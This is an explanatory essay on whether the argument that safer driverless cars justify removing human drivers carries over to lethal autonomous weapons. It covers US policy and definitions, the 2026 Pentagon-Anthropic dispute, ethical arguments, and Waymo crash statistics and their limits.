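# The self-driving car safety analogy for lethal autonomous weapons and where it breaks

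## What do driverless cars and autonomous weapons have in common?

Once driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a law that requires a human driver causes avoidable deaths. Some roboticists, lawyers and philosophers think the same reasoning applies in war: if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier in choosing targets, a rule that keeps soldiers in charge of each attack also causes avoidable deaths.

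Driverless cars and autonomous weapons both take in their surroundings through cameras, radar or other sensors, sort what they detect into categories (a cyclist or a parked van, a tank or a tractor) and act on the result, often before a person could step in. A person still sets the task. The passenger in a driverless taxi picks the destination and the car handles the braking and lane changes, while a commander picks an area and a kind of target and the weapon selects what to hit. If the sorting goes wrong, either machine can kill someone. A human-control mandate puts a person back into the last step by requiring someone to drive the car, or to decide on or supervise the use of lethal force.

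### Who is in the loop

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start with the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an internal policy directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Engaging a target means using force against it. The first version of the directive, from 2012, used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human", but an operator under the directive is still a person.

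This definition depends on what people do after they switch the weapon on, regardless of how clever the software is, so some quite old weapons qualify. Military writers usually describe the person's role by its place in a decision "loop".

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, watches video from thousands of miles away, and the drone launches no missile until a crew member decides to fire. The Pentagon calls weapons in this class "semi-autonomous". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has already picked.

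With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. One example is Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming threats while a sailor watches and can stop it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who used to work on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, point out in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the Navy has had such guns since the 1980s and that they react faster than any human could.

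With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after activation. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving into a target. It detects enemy radar signals and dives into their source without human approval.

Writers often reserve "autonomous weapon" for this last class. The directive's definition is broader and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon too, but the Pentagon treats it more leniently. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attack can skip that review if they target materiel, such as missiles, and not people.

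The lower boundary is also blurry. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks one by one are still attacking the group the commander selected. Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

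Engineers grade a car's automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with some warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at either level the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs nobody ready to take over as long as it stays within its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and situations its makers designed and tested it for. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a person can drive. Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities are at Level 4.

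The rules for a Level 4 car and for an autonomous weapon look similar. When the car reaches the edge of its operating conditions, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon has to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. But a driving level describes how much of a continuous task the car performs, while phrases like "human in the loop" are about a single decision, the decision to attack. A drone could take off, cross a country and land on autopilot and still have a human in the loop if a person decides when it fires.

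### What the law asks of an attacker

A driverless car has to obey traffic law, and the people who use an autonomous weapon must obey the law of war. Two rules of that law come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Both rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States never ratified, though it accepts the two principles.

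Neither distinction nor proportionality sets a limit on error rates. A commander can lawfully cause foreseen civilian deaths if the military advantage is large enough, but aiming at civilians is illegal even if the attack misses and hurts nobody. Distinction requires a machine to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, which is partly a recognition problem like those driverless cars face. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage before an attack, and no sensor measures either.

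Many governments and campaigners want a further requirement, "meaningful human control". The British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase in a 2013 paper on the British government's policy on autonomous weapons. Roughly, it means that people must know enough about a weapon's use, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. On a strict reading, somebody has to look at each target before the weapon fires, which rules out Harpy and probably Phalanx. On a looser reading, close to one that Horowitz and the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre set out in 2015, operators must make informed decisions, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be trained to use a weapon that has been well tested. A commander who sends a Harpy over an area that contains only enemy radars might meet this looser standard.

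The US government avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09 instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this judgment does not require manual control, so a person can decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon and then let it operate alone. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and Tan finds the two standards equally ambiguous.

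In the comparison with cars, the claim that human control leads to more deaths depends on what kind of control a rule requires. Requiring a person to approve every shot could slow a ship's defenses enough to get people killed. Requiring commanders to understand the weapons they send out would put far fewer lives at risk, and it has no obvious equivalent in a law that makes someone hold a steering wheel.

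### Opposite policies on the road and in the military

Mikolaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh compared US policy in the two fields in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). They found that policy treats removing the human as a benefit in transportation, where it is a large part of the technology's value, but as a danger in defense, where people could lose control over decisions about life and death. They propose sorting human control into direct and indirect forms, which they think would help rule-makers more than further argument about the word "autonomy".

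If fewer deaths justify taking the driver out of the car, someone who accepts the comparison will find it inconsistent for the same government to hesitate over replacing the soldier. But US policies on cars and weapons were never complete opposites. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to what many news reports have suggested, and in March 2018 the US government circulated a paper in Geneva on their humanitarian benefits, arguing that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. Since the start of 2026, the Pentagon's policy has moved much closer to the one for transport.

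### Why the question is live

In a January 9, 2026 memo on military AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the more serious charge that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. But Congressional Research Service papers published in late March and late April still present the requirement as part of Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon must by law notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days. The memo more likely shifted the department's priorities toward rapid adoption and left the directive's text unchanged.

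The "any lawful use" policy soon led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was one of four firms that won Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the company asked how the military was using Claude, and officials began to worry that it might try to block uses it disliked. They wanted access for all lawful purposes, so that the law, not a supplier, would set the limits. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

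On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, a competitor, signed a deal on the "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic sued on March 9. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26, but on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay. As of late April, according to the Congressional Research Service, that denial had undone the injunction.

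Amodei's stated objection is that the machines aren't good enough yet, which a cautious regulator might also say of driverless cars. Better test results would answer it. Human Rights Watch also doubts that the machines can tell civilians from combatants, but it adds that nobody could easily hold an operator or developer accountable for what the machines did, and a lower error rate would not fix that. The dispute was also partly about terminology. Horowitz and Kahn argue that Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" are different from the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems", and they doubt that large language models like Claude would add much to a weapon at present. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put a large language model in an autonomous weapon.

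On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and in late July Tan described a 90-day review as still under way. Some in Congress want to write the current standard into law first. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify some of what that involves, such as a means for operators to intervene or end an attack. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang thought the Senate text's chances were uncertain. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the department had set near-term deadlines for it.

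Armed forces have also begun to use such weapons, including in Ukraine, though activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) accept that they haven't been widely deployed. That is one reason so many governments wanted a treaty this year. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The chair of the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted a report by consensus on September 4. After a decade of talks, the group had agreed on how to characterize these weapons, though not yet on a definition.

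The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons.

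*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly favors one. He reports that at about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The final text gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted.

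The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

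## How does the argument from cars to weapons run?

### The case against human drivers

In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard think companies should not sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers. They also think the law should stop people from driving once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do.

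Their reason is the risk that drivers impose on others. A person may have a right to risk their own life, but a much weaker right to endanger people who haven't agreed to it. Every driver does this already, and the public tolerates it when the risk seems necessary and resents it when it doesn't, which is why laws against drunk driving are so popular. If a machine could make the same trip with less danger to others, a person who chose to drive would be adding an unnecessary risk, which would make even a sober driver "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

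Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. Someone hurt in a crash could sue the driver for taking the wheel when the car's own system would have been much less likely to crash, or sue the manufacturer for offering manual control. An immediate ban on human driving would be hard to pass, because people keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving. Sparrow and Howard therefore think governments are more likely to ban manual control in new cars, or to forbid people from taking over a car that can drive itself.

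A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect, but it isn't obvious which drivers it has to be safer than. A small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Someone who judges policies by their total consequences would introduce the car as soon as it was safer than the average driver. A Kantian, who thinks we have duties to each person individually, might object that careful drivers would take on extra risk for other people's benefit, and might wait for a car that is safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard lean toward the average because they think governments should count total lives in matters of public health. They also expect engineers to quickly improve cars from the average driver's level of safety to the best driver's.

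### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for much safer self-driving cars. They built a model of US road deaths and ran it through 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and 40 years after their launch they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first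 scenario.

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more lives in the near term. This result depends largely on the assumption that self-driving cars get safer as they drive more. A large fleet gathers experience much faster than a few test cars with safety drivers, so in the model a strict safety rule also delays the improvements needed to meet it.

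These figures follow from a set of assumptions and are not a forecast. Kalra didn't think they settled the matter. She said one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and guessed that the right time to introduce the cars was somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. She and Groves also pointed out that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had become safer than a human driver. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

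Even the early scenario starts with a car that is safer than the average driver. Neither RAND's numbers nor Sparrow and Howard's argument supports releasing a machine that is worse than the person it replaces.

By early 2026 the road argument was common in the press. Zipper (2026), a critic of the industry's safety claims, wrote that its supporters imply regulations holding back driverless cars are "effectively killing people". In the *New York Times*, a neurosurgeon compared the cars to a drug in a trial. Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the drug works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and the surgeon thought driverless cars had reached that point (quoted by Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*).

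### From the road to the battlefield

Sparrow and Howard want to forbid human control of cars. The argument about weapons doesn't have to go that far, because someone who objects to a human-control mandate only has to argue that the law shouldn't require human control.

Paul Waldman's 2016 column in The Week, *How killer robots will save us all*, is one of the bluntest statements of the comparison. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and so they kill civilians by mistake. Waldman thinks a soldier's gut feeling about a man with a lump under his jacket is just a way of processing information, and that robots will eventually do this far better in the vast majority of situations. Once they do, he argues, refusing to use them will mean sacrificing civilians and soldiers. More than 32,000 Americans died in car crashes in 2014, yet he says people dwell on the rare case in which a computer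 drives someone off a cliff. He expects them to make the same mistake about weapons and accept more deaths overall to avoid a few caused by robots.

Waldman gives no evidence that robots will overtake soldiers, saying only that it is "just a matter of time". Paul Scharre was more careful a year later, in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*. If driverless cars could reduce road deaths, he wrote, "perhaps self-targeting weapons could reduce unnecessary killing in war". He separated factual questions, such as whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake, from questions of judgment, such as how many civilian deaths would be disproportionate. He could imagine machines answering the factual ones. He asked whether people should keep some decisions for themselves even if machines could one day answer both kinds of question.

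In March 2026 Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, put the comparison to Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Schneider asked what ethical objections would remain if drones were better than a "sleep-deprived human on their fifth cigarette", as a Waymo might be better than a human driver. Horowitz replied that the ethical arguments against the weapons would then be "not that persuasive, frankly", as long as a human is still responsible and accountable for the use of force. He thought people often confuse ethical objections with doubts about whether the weapons would work, and he considered many of those doubts legitimate.

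Horowitz's condition makes his position much narrower than Waldman's. He assumes that a trained commander decides to launch the weapon, believes the attack is legal, and is accountable if the attack goes wrong. Many people would call that a form of human control. He also wants a new weapon to be at least as good as existing ones before anyone uses it, which isn't quite the same as being better than a soldier. The interview's subtitle compares the "warbot" with an artillery shell, which can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

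Others have argued, without mentioning cars, that restricting autonomous weapons leads to more deaths. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of being willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian casualties. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril and so has a commercial interest in the question, said there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology" (quoted by Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*). Both men assume that autonomous weapons are the better technology. The comparison with cars is meant to make that assumption plausible by pointing to a machine that has already taken over a dangerous job from people.

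### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People err. Human drivers and human soldiers kill people by mistake.
2. The machine's harm rate is lower. It harms fewer people per mile, or per engagement, than a person doing the same job.
3. Someone can show this before the machine takes over the job.
4. Exposure stays the same. Replacing the person doesn't change how many miles people travel or how many engagements an army carries out.
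5. The harms are morally alike. A death that a machine causes by mistake is no worse than a death that a person causes by mistake.

Therefore, a human-control mandate costs lives, and we should count those deaths against it just as we would count any others.

The number of deaths comes from a short formula:

lives lost to the mandate = exposure × (human harm rate − machine harm rate)

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 engagements in a year. For every 100 engagements, 5 civilians die if soldiers approve each attack and 3 die if machines choose the targets alone. A mandate for human approval would then cause 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 20 more civilian deaths a year. If the machines' rate were 6 per 100 instead, the result would be −10, meaning the mandate would prevent 10 deaths a year.

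Human error shows only that improvement is possible. The conclusion follows only if machines err less, and someone has to be able to establish that they do. Suppose 5 civilians die per 100 engagements under the mandate. An army that can't tell whether its machines would kill 3 or 6 doesn't know whether dropping the mandate would save 20 people or kill 10 more over 1,000 engagements.

The formula also multiplies both harm rates by the same exposure, and that may be wrong even on the road. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that Americans might travel up to 14% more miles by car if older people, people with disabilities and people without licenses could use driverless vehicles. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving and people traveled 14% more miles, deaths would rise by about 2.6% (1.14 × 0.90 = 1.026), though the extra trips would be worth a lot to the people who took them. Kalra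 and Groves allowed for this by letting the amount of driving vary in their model.

"Human harm rate" here means the harm rate under the mandate. Under a loose mandate like the one Horowitz accepts, the machine still picks the targets, so the two harm rates could be nearly equal and the mandate would add almost no harm.

The formula doesn't establish whether the harms are morally alike. RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016), a commentary on military AI, gives the argument that an accidental civilian death is rationally no different when a computer causes it, so a lower death toll should outweigh any qualms about who or what was responsible. It concedes that Americans do see a difference, perhaps because they want a human to be accountable. To people who insist on that difference, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the reply that armies already let automated air defenses make some life-and-death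 decisions, and that insisting on human control might spare us guilt while more people die.

### The charge of a double standard

Aron Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that almost all the usual objections to autonomous weapons also apply to driverless cars, so philosophers who welcome the cars and condemn the weapons are using a double standard.

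One of his examples is responsibility. If an autonomous weapon destroys a village of civilians, it is hard to say who is to blame. The machine can't be a moral agent, the programmers couldn't predict what their learning software would do, and the commander may have understood it even less. Many philosophers conclude that nobody should use such weapons. But a driverless car that kills a pedestrian raises the same problem, and there philosophers try to work out whether the manufacturer or the owner should be liable.

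Dombrovszki makes much the same argument about telling civilians from combatants. A self-driving car in a big city has to interpret a police officer's hand signals, cope with drivers who break the rules and detect pedestrians where they shouldn't be. He doubts that recognizing a combatant is any harder. He admits that this is speculation, and that only evidence can show whether self-driving cars or autonomous weapons would reduce harm.

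Dombrovszki says he isn't arguing in favor of autonomous weapons, only pointing out a bias in the debate. He concludes that unless someone finds a morally relevant difference between these weapons and other potentially lethal AI, we should either welcome both or reject both.

To answer Dombrovszki on his own terms, a critic has to name a feature of autonomous weapons that other weapons or AI systems lack, and explain why it matters. The obvious candidates are that enemies try to deceive the weapons, that the weapons could make wars easier to start, and that the killing is intentional. He replies to the first that both sides want a clear line between fighters and civilians, to the second that earlier military inventions also made war more tempting, and to the third that only leaders and commanders need the right intentions.

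But a critic may not need to find a feature unique to weapons. The same objection can apply to two machines and be much more serious for one of them. It would be reasonable to accept a malfunction that makes one car in a thousand stop at a green light, but not one that sends one missile in a thousand into a school. Dombrovszki himself writes that the trade-off between risks and benefits matters more than whether a technology has security problems at all. By that standard, a large enough difference in degree is sufficient reason to treat weapons differently from cars.

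One can also accept that the two cases are alike and be strict about both. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose objection to autonomous weapons Dombrovszki criticizes, wanted a high bar for any AI that makes life-and-death decisions and thought it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also treats the resemblance as a warning. It lists failures of self-driving cars, such as poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until something goes wrong, and predicts that AI weapons will have them too. Even so, it recommends strict testing and governance over outright bans.

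Even if Dombrovszki is right about the double standard, he has only removed some objections to the weapons. The fact that an objection applies equally to cars is no evidence that any weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, so someone could agree with him about bias and still think the second premise is false.

### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

Most people who reject the conclusion about weapons accept some of the premises. One premise is that people make mistakes, and Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, has more reason than most to accept it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, Ramos's snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were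 wounded.

Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He still wouldn't let a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, reading such a scene takes judgment, which computers lack and more data won't give them. So he accepts the first premise and rejects the second, at least for that kind of fighting. He relies on a general claim about how computers work and doesn't compare the error rates of soldiers and machines, though such a comparison could prove him wrong.

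Amodei's complaint about reliability rejects the second premise only for now. But in remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he also worried about who would oversee a large army of drones that needs no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. The formula leaves out this worry, which would remain even if the drones were perfectly accurate.

Sparrow helped write the road argument and has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, as Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) notes. He explained his view on the weapons in Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a year before the paper on cars. Asked about weapons that would save civilian lives, he answered that "consequentialism plus science fiction" will take you to any conclusion you like. Bombing an enemy kindergarten might shorten a war and save lives overall, but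 it would still be wrong. He thinks combatants owe even their enemies a kind of respect, and that sending a machine to choose whom to kill may violate it.

Sparrow can hold this view without contradiction, even though he and Howard want governments to count lives when they regulate cars, if he rejects the fifth premise for weapons and keeps it for cars. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed to work as intended, and nobody sent it to kill anyone. This defense works only if killing by machine really is disrespectful, which Sparrow himself says depends partly on social conventions that could change.

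The appropriate rules depend on which premise fails. If machines make more mistakes than soldiers, or nobody can tell whether they do, it makes sense to keep the mandate and continue testing. If machines make fewer mistakes but lead armies to attack more often, limits on their use might be enough. If killing by machine is wrong in itself, no test result would justify it.

The answer can also vary with the kind of combat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. Sparrow finds it plausible that a machine could tell a military submarine from a civilian one, or identify a radar signal better than a human in a fast air battle. If they are right, requiring a person to approve every attack could increase deaths at sea while reducing them in a city.

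## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars have been much safer than human drivers in the places where they have driven most. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000.

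| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People outside the car benefit too. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected of human drivers. The figure for serious injuries, which includes deaths, is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone.

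### Building the comparison

The method comes from a series of papers by Waymo's researchers. The main one, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo now uses the same method on newer data and publishes the results on its website.

The researchers first have to decide which crashes to count. Federal rules have required Waymo to report even trivial bumps, and in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about a bump like that, so the headline results cover only crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag, which police records capture better.

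The human benchmark is the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, divided by the miles people drove there. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because Waymo's rate is per car. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make a Waymo exactly as safe as a human look twice as dangerous.

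The researchers also adjust for location. Dense neighborhoods have more crashes, and a taxi goes where its customers are, so they weight each part of a city in the human benchmark by its share of Waymo's mileage. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Crashes are also more common late at night, but the researchers can't match the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

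Finally, they correct for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so for every 68 on record the researchers assume there were 100. This raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this correction.

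The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's record, these drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

Newer cars don't explain the gap either. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

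### An outside check

A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, ran its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's method adds the human crashes that went unreported, while IIHS removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary person wouldn't have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes IIHS examined, from several companies, only 22% remained.

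Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate. Their injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, almost exactly what Waymo itself found. IIHS still relied on the crash reports that companies send to the government and on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily, so its study checks the method more than the raw data.

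The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injuries for San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the lower IIHS figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. These would affect minor crashes most, so the injury figures are safer to rely on.

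### Being in a crash and causing one

All these rates count the crashes a car was involved in, whoever caused them. A perfect driver would still be in some crashes, because other people would run into it. Waymo doesn't publish information about fault, which it regards as a legal question.

Rear-end collisions give a rough idea of who hits whom. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crashes from every company that reports them to the government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. Abrupt braking could distort this ratio by causing driverless cars to be hit more often. Jang found no sign of that, but the test was whether cars were stationary at impact, which doesn't show how suddenly they had braked.

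Waymo's breakdown by crash type fits this pattern. Its injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but front-to-rear crashes are down only 48% and now make up about half of its remaining injury crashes. In a large share of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo.

A car can also cause a crash without touching anything, for example by making two other drivers swerve into each other. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data don't list the untouched vehicle either. This treats driverless cars and human drivers equally, but the comparison could miss some of the harm driverless cars cause if they confuse other drivers more often than human drivers do.

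About half of driverless cars that crash have nobody inside, which reduces injuries but doesn't show that the cars drive better. In Jang's severity comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo's best answer is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

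### Where the record stops

Waymo's results apply to surface streets in five metropolitan areas with almost no snow. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has recently had the most trouble, because the company hasn't yet driven enough miles on them.

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It paused them in May 2026, issued a recall in June after its cars had driven into closed construction zones, and resumed the rides later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the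 company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and that it has given no timeline.

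These incidents are consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes that hurt someone. But a car that drives among road workers endangers them even if it hits nobody, and a regulator who waited for the injury statistics to change would act only after a worker was hurt. The incidents also show how errors can repeat across a fleet. Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, presumably because they run the same software.

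Shared software can also be an advantage. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, points out that a person who passes a stopped school bus may never learn from it, while one update can correct thousands of cars. This advantage depends on the update working. Waymo changed its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, but officials in Austin later reported more cases. California's regulators also said Waymo's earlier fixes hadn't solved the construction-zone problem.

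Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless service in San Francisco with human ride-hailing. Over about a million miles, Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers. Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, crashed significantly more often than the human drivers over about three-quarters of a million miles. Both samples were small, and the count included minor crashes.

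IIHS later identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company published its driverless mileage. The strong results therefore cover only Waymo and provide little evidence about the safety of driverless cars in general.

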